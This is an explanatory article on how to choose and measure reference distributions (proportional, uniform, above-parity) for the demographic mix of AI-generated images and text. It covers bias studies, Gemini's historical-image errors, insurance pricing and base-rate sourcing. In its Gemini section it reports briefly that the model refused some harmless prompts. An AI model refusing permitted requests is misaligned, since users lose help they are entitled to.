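# Choosing descriptive or normative reference distributions for model outputs about social groups

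## What a reference distribution is

A reference distribution is the mix of people against which someone judges a generative model's outputs. A generative model is a computer program that produces text or images in reply to a written request, or prompt. Many prompts mention a kind of person without giving the person's sex, age or ethnic group. A picture of an engineer has to show somebody, so the model fills in the missing details. One picture reveals little about how it does this. But if a user types "show me an engineer" 100 times, some share of the engineers pictured will be women, and people can disagree about whether that share is right.

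Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, ran almost this test on four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image models that anyone can download. For each of 20 occupations, they generated 100 images per model, 20 from each of five prompts. A face-analysis program then labelled each face as a man's or a woman's. The program labelled 96 or 97 of every 100 engineers as men. These are older models, so the result is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a description of the products of late 2026.

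Whether a model's output is biased depends on what it is compared with. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in an old, neutral sense to mean deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In the US figures they cite, women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the general population in gender makeup. Whether either deviates from a moral standard depends on the standard and on facts not included in the percentages.

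The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a similar account in the book *Bias*. For example, a biased coin departs systematically from the even odds of a fair one. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that some systematic departures are just mistakes, since a person who always makes the same slip in long division is not biased. The objection narrows which departures count as bias, but a standard is still needed to identify them. Unlike the standard for a fair coin, the standard for engineers is disputed.

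Gupta and Brown scored every batch of images by two standards: its distance from an even split of men and women, and the gap between its share of women and the share in US labour statistics. Women are 16% of engineers in those statistics, and the engineer images missed the even split by 46 or 47 points and the labour figure by 12 or 13. The newest of the four models drew teachers who were 55% women, which is 5 points from an even split but 19 points below the actual 74%. Its pilots were 2% women, which is 48 points from an even split but only 7 points below the actual 9%. The teachers therefore score better than the pilots against an even split and worse against the labour statistics, and generating more images would not settle which score to use.

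### Base rates and targets

A base rate is the share of a stated population that belongs to a group or has a trait. The 16% for engineers is a base rate that describes employed people in the United States in 2023. The population, place and period behind a base rate form its reference class, and model output that matches one reference class poorly can match another better. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, generated 100 images per prompt with each of three models and compared the racial mix with US census data. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest from the census data, at an average distance of 0.45 on a scale from 0 (identical mixes) to 1 (no overlap). But they note that its output, with many Asian faces, looks more like the world's population.

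A reference distribution is the mix of social groups that someone chooses to compare a model's outputs against. It may or may not be a base rate, which is a fact about a population that a statistician can get right or wrong. Choosing a reference distribution does not by itself mean wanting the outputs to match it. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, compare a language model with US labour data but state that they do not consider those data a target. Mucher and colleagues take the same position on the census. They leave open whether a model should reproduce the actual share of US lawyers who are Black, about 5%, or show a more equal profession.

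When someone wants the outputs to match a reference distribution, that distribution becomes a target. A descriptive target reflects the real world. A prescribed (or normative) target is a mix that someone judges to be right, whether or not it matches the real world. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of work on image models, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) say that researchers often blur the step from measuring to prescribing. The survey reserves "bias" for a measured disparity and "fairness" for the norm that says what the outputs should look like.

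Three kinds of target are common. To compare them, suppose that women make up 30% of workers in a hypothetical occupation in the relevant country and year.

- A **proportional target** uses the real shares: 30 women in 100 images.
- A **uniform target** gives each group an equal share: 50 women and 50 men.
- An **above-parity target** shows the under-represented group as the majority: at least 51 women. It fixes no single number, so take 70 for the sake of the example.

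The table gives the error, in images, for four possible sets of 100. A minus sign means too few women.

| Women in 100 images | Proportional target (30) | Uniform target (50) | Above-parity target (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −20 | −40 | −60 |
| 30 | 0 | −20 | −40 |
| 50 | +20 | 0 | −20 |
| 70 | +40 | +20 | 0 |

Only the set with 10 women has too few women by every column, so it is easy to judge. Much of the published evidence on male-dominated jobs resembles this set. People disagree about the sets with 30 and 50 women, each of which matches one target exactly and misses another by 20 images.

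Names for these targets vary from paper to paper. Smith and colleagues call the proportional target "proportional representation" and the uniform target "demographic parity". Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), who surveyed US users in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, use the terms "proportional", "uniform" and "substantive" equality. In their example of ten pictures of chief executives, proportional equality calls for one woman, uniform equality for five and substantive equality for ten. "Above-parity" is the safer label for the last of these because "substantive equality" is used differently in writing on discrimination law. Richter and colleagues report that some scholars warn against equating it with positive action.

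"Proportional" refers to the number a developer chooses as a target, while "descriptive" refers to the reason for choosing it. If women make up 30% of the occupation, a developer may adopt 30% because the pictures should be accurate, or may prescribe it because users ought to see real shares. The reason starts to matter when the real share changes. If women's share rises to 40%, a descriptive target rises with it, while a uniform target stays at 50%.

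Developers can also build prescribed targets into a model through its training data. Danks and London describe a system for allocating healthcare whose developers train it on data with the distribution they want, because its decisions will shape the future population. The developers accept statistical bias to avoid moral bias, which is coherent as long as they know which standard they have given up. A prescribed mix causes problems when it is applied to prompts it does not suit, as with the images of German wartime soldiers from Google's Gemini model.

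### Leaving a model alone is also a choice

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, ask which demographic mix a model should produce when the prompt does not specify one. They treat the answer as something to declare openly and let others contest. Even if a developer declares nothing and leaves the model as it came out of training, the pictures it generates will still have a demographic mix.

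A model's default output comes partly from its training data, including how that data is captioned. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's output with the captioned web images it was trained on. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those in the generated ones. The captions explain much of the difference. People tend to mention a worker's sex when it is unexpected: 68% of the training images of female mechanics had captions that gave the sex, against 30% for male mechanics. A prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't give the sex, and among training images of engineers whose captions also left it out, women were 10%, the same as in the generated images. The default for "engineer" therefore reflects how people write captions as well as whom they photograph,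 and neither measures the share of women in the profession.

Tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, then changes the mix again. Gadhia and colleagues measured this in OLMo 3, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released a copy after every stage. They asked each copy for short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't specify the worker's sex. Compared with the raw model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 3.14 times after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions.

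Suppose the raw model makes 30% of the characters in an occupation women. Multiplying those odds of 30 to 70 by those three figures gives shares of roughly 50%, 54% and 57%. The model would have moved from a proportional mix to an above-parity one. It is far from clear that anyone intended this. In the example answers used for tuning, female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and mentions of the chosen occupations leaned male. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither fact accounts for the shift.

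*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It reports that GPT-2 XL, a language model from before such tuning became common, gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist, whereas newer, heavily tuned models more often write about women than men. These models differ in much besides tuning, so the OLMo comparison, which follows a single model through its stages, is the better guide to what tuning does.

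Developers who keep a model's default distribution usually haven't checked it, and they also can't assume that it is close to the real one. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared two image generators on occupations that are balanced between the sexes in Finnish statistics. Women made up 48% of the people in Ideogram's images and 3% of those in DALL·E 3's. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, checked 43 occupations and found that one model came within 5 percentage points of US labour data for eight of them, and another model for seven. Language models also differ from labour data, but not all in the same direction. For an occupation with about 36% women, *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found 6.1 percentage points fewer women in generated character profiles than in the labour data, averaged over several models. OLMo 3 showed more women than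 the labour data in all but the most male-dominated jobs.

### Why insurance is a useful comparison

Insurers have lived with a similar problem for much longer. They hold accurate data on how groups differ on average, and some laws forbid them to price by those differences. Since 21 December 2012, as Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, recount, every insurer operating in the European Union has had to offer men and women the same premiums and benefits. Regulators, judges and actuaries have therefore had to say, in detail and with money at stake, when a true statement about a group may be used and when it may not. The comparison has one large limit. A premium is something an insurer does to a particular person, who has to pay it. An image or a sentence from a model usually conveys something about people, and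 no engineer pays more because 97 of 100 pictures show men. ("Usually" matters here: companies also use language models to screen job applicants, and then the output feeds into a decision about someone.)

In insurance, actuarial fairness is the principle that each person's premium should equal the expected cost of their risk. Unisex pricing means charging men and women the same premium if their other characteristics are the same.

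Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026) put the contrast in symbols in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*. Let *Y* be a customer's loss, *X* the ordinary rating factors, such as the power of a car, and *D* a sensitive attribute, such as sex. The actuarially fair premium is E[*Y* | *X*, *D*], the average loss among people who share both *X* and *D*. A common premium is E[*Y* | *X*], the average among people who share *X*. Suppose 70% of drivers with the same *X* are men, who cost an insurer an average of 600 euros a year, and 30% are women, who cost 400. The actuarially fair premium is then 600 euros for men and 400 for women, while the common premium is 0.7 × 600 + 0.3 × 400 = 540 euros for everyone.

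The European rule restricts the price an insurer charges, but not what the insurer may know. Denuit and colleagues distinguish the technical premium, an internal estimate that generally varies with sex, from the commercial premium, which the customer pays and which must not vary with sex. They describe the first as a prediction and the second as a decision about the policyholder. A picture of an unnamed engineer is normally neither a prediction nor such a decision, so a rule written for premiums cannot simply be applied to pictures.

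## Deciding what kind of statement the output makes

Whether a developer can use a prescribed target depends on what kind of statement the output makes. A user who asks what share of US engineers are women wants the real figure, 16%, and even a developer who wishes it were 50% has no reason to build a model that answers 50%. A request for a picture of an engineer has no single right answer, so a prescribed target is an option. Requests about people fall into five kinds.

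| Kind of request | Example | Targets it admits |
|---|---|---|
| Specific or historical fact | "German soldiers in 1943" | Descriptive: the people who were there |
| Question about a statistic | "What share of US engineers are women?" | Descriptive: the base rate |
| Generic example | "A nurse" | Descriptive or prescribed |
| Simulated population | "Invent 1,000 US engineers so I can try out a survey" | Descriptive, unless the user asks for another mix |
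| Judgement or decision about an individual | "Which of these four applicants should I hire?" | None: the answer depends on the applicants |

A prescribed target does not apply when the output states a historical fact or a statistic. Getting the fact wrong, or answering for the wrong country or year, is simply an error. When the output is a generic example of "a nurse", neither a man nor a woman is a wrong answer, because the words don't specify gender.

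The mix of a simulated population matters because the user will combine its members' answers. Suppose 40% of female engineers and 20% of male engineers favour some proposal. A simulated panel with 16% women, the actual share among engineers, gives 0.16 × 40 + 0.84 × 20 = 23.2% in favour. A panel with equal numbers of men and women gives 30%, which overstates support among engineers. If a user asks for 500 of each in order to compare the sexes, the model should provide them.

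A decision about one person has no target distribution. An employer can't use a mix of groups to determine which of four applicants is the best, although an auditor can look at thousands of such decisions and check whether one group fares worse.

Some prompts are hard to sort. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) presents DivBench, a set of 60 prompts divided into those that leave sex and race open, such as "CEO" and "farmer", and those that fix one of them. It classes "pope" as fixing sex, since only a baptized man can become pope. That works for a picture of a past pope, but less well for the cover of a novel about the first female pope. It treats "president of the United States" the same way because no woman has held the office. But no rule bars women from the office, so the user could want either a past president or an example of someone in the role. It also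 classes "Olympic medal winner" as fixing race, which is hard to defend.

### The Gemini images of February 2024

Google designed its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people in response to generic requests, but Gemini did the same for historical ones. About three weeks after launching the image feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, a pause that Morris (2024) reported on 22 February in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Fairness Problem* (2025) lists some of the images that drew complaints. When users asked for the Founding Fathers of the United States, Gemini drew a Native American man, a Black man and an Asian man. When they asked for Nazis, it drew an Asian woman and a Black man in 1943 German uniforms.

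A day after the pause, Google published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), in which a senior vice president named two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

Raghavan's post roughly sorts requests into two kinds. When users ask for football players or someone walking a dog, he writes, they may want a range of people. When they ask for "a Black teacher in a classroom", "a white veterinarian with a dog", or people in particular historical settings, the picture should match the request. He justifies the range by saying that Gemini's users live all over the world, so it is a prescribed target based on what users want. He doesn't say what share each group should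 have, or whether "tuning" meant further training or extra words that Google's software added to each prompt. Google is not a neutral source on its own mistake, but experiments on other image models have reproduced the main fault.

### What a request for diversity does to accuracy

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu et al., 2024) introduces DoFaiR, a benchmark built from 756 groups of people in historical events. Each entry records which races or sexes took part. The language model GPT-4o proposed the entries and labelled them from Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct. Two image models, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, drew each group, first from a plain prompt and then with an added phrase such as "from diverse gender / racial groups". A face-analysis program labelled the images.

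They report that the added phrases increased the divergence from real diversity levels by 181.66% and cut factual accuracy by 11.03%. The first figure sounds more dramatic than the change in the images. Divergence is the number of groups in an image minus the number in the historical record, divided by the number of groups the program can label, which is seven for race. DALL·E 3's racial divergence rose from 19% to 28% with one phrase and 31% with the other, so the average image went from about 1.3 racial groups too many to 2.0 or 2.2.

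The 181.66% is the average of four relative increases for DALL·E 3. The two for race are 50% and 63%, while the two for gender are above 300%, mostly because the starting divergence was only 5%. One row of the gender results is identical for both image models to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error. The race results are safer evidence. Accuracy there is the share of the seven racial groups that an image correctly includes or leaves out, and DALL·E 3's average fell from 64.9% to about 56.5%.

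So asking for diversity did reduce accuracy, but DALL·E 3 was not very accurate to begin with. Wan and colleagues also tried a remedy, in which a language model read Wikipedia passages about the participants and added the relevant facts to the image prompt. Accuracy on race then rose to 68.6% with one diversity phrase and 69.5% with the other, both higher than with the plain prompt.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, prove that accuracy and diversity conflict, but only in a narrow sense. They wrote two kinds of question about each of 19 US statistics, such as the poverty rate and life expectancy. Objective questions ask which group has the highest or lowest figure. Subjective questions describe a scene, such as a security guard judging which of four people is least likely to have shoplifted, and the researchers want the answers to favour no group.

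Their proof concerns questions with *k* possible answers. If a model gives the correct answer a share *a* of the time, the evenness of its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, can be at most

−*a* log *a* / log *k* − (1 − *a*) log[(1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1)] / log *k*.

With two options, a model that guesses at random (*a* = 0.5) can reach an evenness of 1. The limit falls to 0.47 at 90% accuracy and to 0 at 100%, because a model that is always correct names the same group every time it is asked about a given statistic.

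But this limit applies when someone scores the same set of answers both ways. A model can be accurate about statistics and even-handed about the people in the shop, because those are different questions. GPT-4o chose the correct sex in 96% of the objective questions and the correct race in 55%, and it scored 97 out of 100 for fairness on the subjective ones. That fairness score needs careful interpretation, because its formula gives full marks to a model that answers "male" to everything. The theorem is a good reason to sort requests before choosing a target, but it doesn't show that developers must trade accuracy for fairness overall.

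The image models did much worse on the objective questions. DALL·E 3, the best of the four, was right about sex 58% of the time and about race 30% of the time, compared with 50% and 25% for guessing. Huang and colleagues asked for a portrait of a person representing the highest or lowest rate. They were asking about a statistic by requesting an example, and one portrait is a poor way to answer that kind of question.

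Two newer papers looked for both kinds of failure. In one, Friedrich and colleagues generated 100 images for each DivBench prompt. Nearly all the models they tested followed prompts that specified a sex or race, but showed too narrow a range of people when the prompt left these open. Adobe's Firefly showed the widest range and was also the most likely to change what the prompt had specified. The researchers then had a language model decide which attributes each prompt left open before Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated the images. This widened the range without the errors caused by varying sex and race at random. The result is encouraging for clear cases, but the benchmark counts a decision as correct when it matches the researchers' own classification of the prompt.

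*FairImagen* (2025), which presents a method for balancing the demographics of people in generated images, reports a similar problem. Its method and a competing one produced more women on prompts that the paper treats as historically male, which it describes as contradicting historical facts. One of its examples is a blacksmith. A prompt for a blacksmith is a historical request if it specifies a date and place, but otherwise it is arguably a request for a generic example, and showing a woman is not an error.

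### Whether language models know when groups differ

Language models also make the Gemini mistake in text. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) argues that researchers have trained and tested models to treat all groups alike, even where the groups differ in ways that matter. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks it reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

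Wang and colleagues divide benchmarks into three types. Descriptive benchmarks contain questions about facts. Normative benchmarks contain questions about what ought to happen, so the answers depend on values that the designers should state. Correlation benchmarks measure associations, for example by having a model complete "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". Most generic examples belong to this third type, as did more than half of the earlier benchmarks. Wang and colleagues wrote no new correlation benchmarks because such prompts do not specify whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

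Their own test covers eight scenarios, with 2,000 multiple-choice questions in each and 16,000 in all.

| Scenario | Type | What the questions ask |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Descriptive | Which of two countries has the larger share of a religion |
| Occupation | Descriptive | Which group is overrepresented in a US job |
| Law | Descriptive | When US law allows different treatment |
| Asylum | Descriptive | Which religious group has the better claim of persecution |
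| Assumptions | Normative | Which of two assumptions about people is more harmful |
| Offensive phrases | Normative | Which of two phrases is more harmful |
| Affirmative action | Normative | Whether a group's share of an occupation should be raised |
| Cultural appropriation | Normative | Who should avoid a practice, such as wearing a war bonnet |

In each scenario, the correct answer to 1,000 questions singles out one group, and the correct answer to the other 1,000 treats both groups the same. For the first 1,000, let *A* be the number of times the model picks the correct group, *B* the wrong group, and *C* "the same". For the other 1,000, let *D* and *E* be the numbers of times it picks one group or the other. The two scores are:

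- **DiffAware** = *A* / (*A* + *B* + *C*), the share of real differences that the model recognises.
- **CtxtAware** = *A* / (*A* + *D* + *E*), which falls when the model draws distinctions where there should be none.

Random guessing scores one third on both DiffAware and CtxtAware. Suppose a model picks the correct group in the first 1,000 questions but also picks a group in the other 1,000. Its DiffAware is 1, but its CtxtAware is 1,000/2,000 = 0.5.

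The researchers tested ten models in late 2024: two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o had the highest fairness scores on older benchmarks (0.95 to 1.0 and 0.97 to 0.99), but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new scenarios. Stanford HAI interprets a score of 0.75 to mean that a model wrongly treats groups the same in 25% of cases. Under the DiffAware formula, that 25% can also include answers that pick the wrong group. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

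Telling a model to be unbiased usually made its answers worse. Wang and colleagues tried four such instructions from earlier research on three of the larger models, and DiffAware fell in nearly every case. It fell more on the normative scenarios, but it also fell on factual questions. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer, after the instruction, that neither sex was. The asylum questions were the exception. Instructions to pay attention to group differences raised DiffAware on the normative scenarios but generally lowered CtxtAware, so the models distinguished between groups more often without getting better at judging when to do so.

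The descriptive and normative results deserve different weight. A wrong answer about the religious make-up of Togo is a factual error. In the affirmative action scenario, the answer scored as correct is that there should be a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts, because Black Americans are underrepresented in that well-paid job. Someone who rejects affirmative action would count that answer as a mistake. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise against averaging the eight scenarios.

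The scores also depend heavily on how a question is laid out. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, put questions from the same eight scenarios to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran each of 22 layouts five times. The layouts differed in how they listed the answers and in whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. Layout accounted for a median of 90% of the variation in DiffAware and 85% in CtxtAware. The only other source of variation was chance between repeated runs, so these percentages don't measure how far the scores moved. But changing the layout also changed the ranking of models, and some moved from one end to the other. This is a good reason to distrust any ranking based on a single layout. It casts less doubt on the finding about debiasing, because nearly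 all the changes there went in the same direction.

Newer models still have trouble deciding whether a question calls for distinguishing between groups. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that models default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether a question called for such a distinction before answering it. On the four normative scenarios, this approach had the best DiffAware score of the five prompting methods tested in 28 of 40 combinations of model and scenario.

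The models often sorted the questions badly in the first step, though. Half the questions in each scenario call for a distinction, but GPT-5.6 Luna classified 97% of the affirmative action questions and only 11% of the cultural appropriation questions that way. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' sorting with the correct labels, the answers improved in these two scenarios but hardly changed in the two about harmful assumptions and phrases. Asking a model to sort requests first is sensible, but a developer can't assume that it will sort them well or act on the result.

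### Describing people and deciding about a person

A true statistic about a group can do harm when a model applies it to one member of the group. Huang and colleagues tested this by adding real statistics before their subjective questions. When the prompt stated which sex had the highest rate of something, GPT-4o picked a person of that sex in 66% of the cases that asked for the highest, compared with 50% for an even-handed model. For race, it picked the group with the highest rate in 50% of cases, compared with 25% for an even-handed model. The statistics gave no information about how the individuals in the scene differed within their groups.

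It is less obvious what the model should do instead. Huang and colleagues want it to choose at random, which favours no group. But a security guard who accuses people at random does not treat them well either, and "there is no way to tell" would be a better answer. Wang and colleagues similarly think that refusing to answer is probably right for an older benchmark's questions about who should receive a donated organ.

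When a model has to choose between people, a natural test is whether it selects otherwise similar candidates from different groups equally often. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), from the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, describes experiments of this kind. When the outcome was favourable to the person selected, most models showed no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups. There was a very small difference when all the models' decisions were pooled, but it disappeared when the researchers removed the field stating each candidate's ethnicity. Each group's share of the occupation plays no part in this test, so if 16% of engineers are women, that does not justify giving a female applicant a 16% chance of selection.

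Setting an insurance premium is a decision about a person. The distinction between describing and deciding also matters in the legal argument over speech and conduct. Even a single sentence can be hard to classify. The Turkish phrase "o bir doktor" means "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", because Turkish uses one pronoun for both. The doctor may be a real person whose sex is known to the writer but missing from the translation program's input. If the program picks "he" because most doctors in its data are men, it uses a group average to make a claim about an individual. Picking "he" or "she" with equal probability would be no better founded. Wang and colleagues point to a practical solution, which is to show the user both translations.

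### What many generic examples add up to

One picture of a nurse is not a claim about how many nurses are men. It is harder to decide whether a thousand such pictures amount to one, and they can be read in two ways.

The first reading treats each output only as an example. A picture of a woman flying an airliner is accurate because some airline pilots are women, and it would still be accurate if the model drew 100 female pilots and no male ones. On this reading, accuracy gives a developer no reason to prefer real-world proportions, so the developer has to choose a target on other grounds, such as what users want.

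The second reading is that examples together imply how common something is. Someone who sees many pictures of male engineers may conclude that almost all engineers are men, as they might after walking around an engineering firm. Researchers adopt this reading, at least for measurement, when they compare a batch of images with a census. Mucher and colleagues found that Imagen 4 Fast, a Google model, overrepresented white people by 20% in its pictures of workers. It also underrepresented Black people relative to the census for every prompt where their census share was above 5%. This criticism can only apply to the batch as a whole, because no single image in it was false.

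If readers take a batch of outputs to describe the real population, a prescribed mix can mislead them too. Women are 16% of engineers in the labour figures, so a batch with 3% women is 13 points below the actual share, and an even split is 34 points above it. There may be good reasons to show the even split anyway, but anyone who objects to the first batch as inaccurate has to count the even split's inaccuracy against it as well.

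The number of pictures each person sees also matters. Suppose women make up 16% of the engineers a model draws, matching the labour statistics, and each user gets four separate pictures. The chance that all four show men is 0.84⁴, or about 50%, so about half of the model's users see no women even though its total output matches the statistics. With an even split, the figure would be about 6%. Developers could reasonably choose different targets for the same prompt, depending on whether they worry about the total stock of images online or about what each user sees.

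The second reading also depends on viewers inferring a group's share from the examples they see. DoFaiR and DivBench can't settle whether they do, because they count faces in images and don't measure what viewers believe afterward. The first reading is safer for a single illustration, while the second is more plausible for a large set of images that people will look through as a whole or that a developer will use to train another model.

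A user can narrow the choice by being more specific, but a prompt that sounds like a request for accuracy can make the outputs less representative. Asked for "a typical engineer", a model could reasonably draw a man every time, because most US engineers are men. The batch would then contain no women, which is further from the real share of 16% than the images that Gupta and Brown collected.

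## Finding the base rate and comparing a model with it

A developer who wants a descriptive target needs a number to aim at. Finding one takes five steps.

1. State the population, place and period, such as people working as nurses in the United States in 2025.
2. Find out who counts that population. It is usually a national statistics office, but it may be a professional register or a list of office-holders.
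3. Check which people the source includes. The word in the prompt and the label in the table may not cover the same people.
4. Check how the source sorts people into groups, and whether one person can belong to two of them.
5. Write down the figure with its date and version.

The third step can change the base rate a lot. For US occupations, the usual source is the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes yearly averages from a survey of households. Its table for 2025 has no row for "teacher". Women were 97.1% of preschool and kindergarten teachers, 79.2% of elementary and middle school teachers, 56.5% of secondary school teachers and 52.3% of those in colleges and universities. Any single figure for teachers, such as the 74% that Gupta and Brown used, depends on which rows it includes. "Engineer" has the same problem, since women were 11.2% of mechanical engineers and 24.9% of chemical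 engineers.

The date of a base rate also matters. In 2017, Danks and London reported that 7.8% of aerospace engineers were women. The bureau's figure for 2025 is 10.9%. Some of that change may be noise, because the survey reaches only a sample of a small occupation. The bureau also warns that its 2025 averages are not strictly comparable with other years because they leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey.

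### How many chief executives are women?

Suppose a user asks for "a chief executive" and the developer wants the pictures to match reality. Three current figures are available.

| Population | Period | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| People working as chief executives in the United States | 2025 | 33.0% of 1.8 million |
| Heads of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue | June 2026 | 11% (55 of 500) |
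| Heads of the Global 500, the largest companies in the world | August 2026 | 6.8% (34 of 500) |

The first figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the second from Lake's *Women run a record 11% of Fortune 500 companies in 2026* (2026), and the third from Hinchliffe's *A record 34 women now run Fortune Global 500 companies* (2026). The figures are compatible because few of the 1.8 million people in the labour statistics can be running giant companies. Most must head smaller organisations, where women are evidently more common at the top. Hinchliffe notes that even within the Fortune 500, women still tend to lead the smaller companies.

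The difference between the US and world lists is harder to interpret because the Global 500 includes companies from countries where fewer women reach the top job and also has a higher revenue cutoff. Its smallest company had revenue of $33 billion, compared with $7.47 billion for the smallest in the Fortune 500. A developer who wants a figure for Japan or Germany should therefore look for a count of that country's chief executives rather than adjust the US figure.

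Suppose a model draws 20 women in 100 pictures of chief executives. That is 13 percentage points below the share of women in the labour statistics and 9 points above their share in the Fortune 500. Two auditors could therefore report opposite biases from the same pictures without either making a mistake.

Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. Everyone belongs to many classes, each with its own rate, and the facts alone don't determine which class to use. An instruction to "match reality" therefore doesn't specify a number until someone chooses a class. A common rule is to use the narrowest class that has reliable figures, but this works only if the request narrows the class. For "the head of a Fortune 500 company", the rate is 11%. A bare "chief executive" could mean the owner of a small firm or the head of General Motors. The labour figure better fits the literal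 meaning of the words, while the Fortune 500 figure may be closer to what many users picture. The developer should record the choice as a judgement about what the prompt means.

The base rate for a chosen reference class still needs a date. Women ran 7.4% of the Fortune 500 in 2020, so a target set then and never revised would now be almost 4 points too low. Sources published on the same day can also differ. A newsletter that Fortune (2026) published on the same day as Lake's article put the number of women at 56, or 11.2%. The difference of one company matters little here, but a discrepancy like this takes time to trace if nobody recorded which page the number came from.

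### When there is no trustworthy rate

Official tables lack some of the figures a developer may need. The bureau prints no percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, which leaves out actuaries, economists and legislators. A developer can easily count legislators from their chambers' membership lists. For actuaries, a developer could ask a professional body, combine several years of survey data, or use the figures for a broader occupation. The table also has no figures for non-binary people, and it doesn't combine sex with race, so it doesn't give the share of lawyers who are Black women.

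Base rates are often unavailable outside occupations. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) had five image models generate pictures of people in 1,405 everyday activities, as well as in occupations, places and scenes with common objects. Only about 3% of the images for a group of lawn-mowing prompts showed women. Men may well mow more lawns, but the researchers had no statistics precise enough to tell whether the images exaggerated the difference. They claim to have shown exaggeration only for occupations and offer it as a hypothesis for the other prompts.

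A developer without a reliable base rate can still use a range. Every figure in the table for women's share of chief executives lies between about 7% and 33%, so a large batch with no women is inaccurate whichever figure is right. The table doesn't show which number within that range is accurate. A developer who picks one because it seems fair has chosen a prescribed target and should label it as one.

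Some available rates measure the wrong thing. Suppose 10% of the people in each of two groups carry illegal drugs, and the police search a random 30% of the first group and a random 10% of the second. If every search of a carrier leads to an arrest, the arrest rate will be 3% for the first group and 1% for the second. This threefold difference comes entirely from how often the police searched each group. In real data, offending rates may differ too, but arrest figures alone can't separate those differences from differences in policing.

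Diagnoses have the same weakness. If 4% of boys and 4% of girls have some condition, and doctors recognise three quarters of the cases in boys but only half of those in girls, medical records will show rates of 3% for boys and 2% for girls. Labour statistics are less prone to this problem because someone hired as an engineer is an engineer, even if the hiring was unfair, whereas an arrest is only a proxy for an offence.

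When a user asks for an arrest rate, the model should give it and call it an arrest rate. For claims about offending or illness, the better sources collect data the same way from everyone, as surveys of crime victims and random screening studies try to do. Where no such source exists, there is no descriptive distribution for a picture of "a criminal" to match.

A model's training data can't supply a missing base rate. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label about 200 million people in a public collection of captioned web images. Men, and people the software labelled as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared alongside crime-related content more often than expected. This finding describes what people publish on the web, which is a poor guide to who commits crimes.

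### Measuring the distance

The simplest comparison is the difference in shares, the group's share of the outputs minus its base rate. If 30 of 100 pictured chief executives are women, the difference is −3 percentage points against the labour statistics and +19 against the Fortune 500.

With more than two groups, an auditor can use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

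TV = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

Here *pᵢ* is group *i*'s share of the outputs and *qᵢ* is its base rate. Suppose four groups make up 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% of an occupation, but 80%, 10%, 10% and 0% of the images. The differences are 20, 10, 5 and 5 points, so the distance is 40/2 = 20%. Matching the occupation would mean replacing 20 of every 100 images. With only two groups, the distance is the absolute difference in either group's share.

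The total variation distance doesn't show which groups are missing. In the example, the smallest group doesn't appear in the images at all, yet it contributes only 5 of the 40 points. The formula also requires categories that don't overlap. The bureau's figures for the whole US workforce in 2025 are 75.7% white, 12.7% Black, 7.5% Asian and 20.0% Hispanic, which add up to 115.9% because Hispanic people can be of any race. An auditor has to find or construct separate categories, such as "white and not Hispanic", before using the formula.

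Averages over many occupations can also mislead. If a model's share of women is 20 percentage points too high in one job and 20 too low in another, the average difference is zero. Averaging the absolute differences avoids this.

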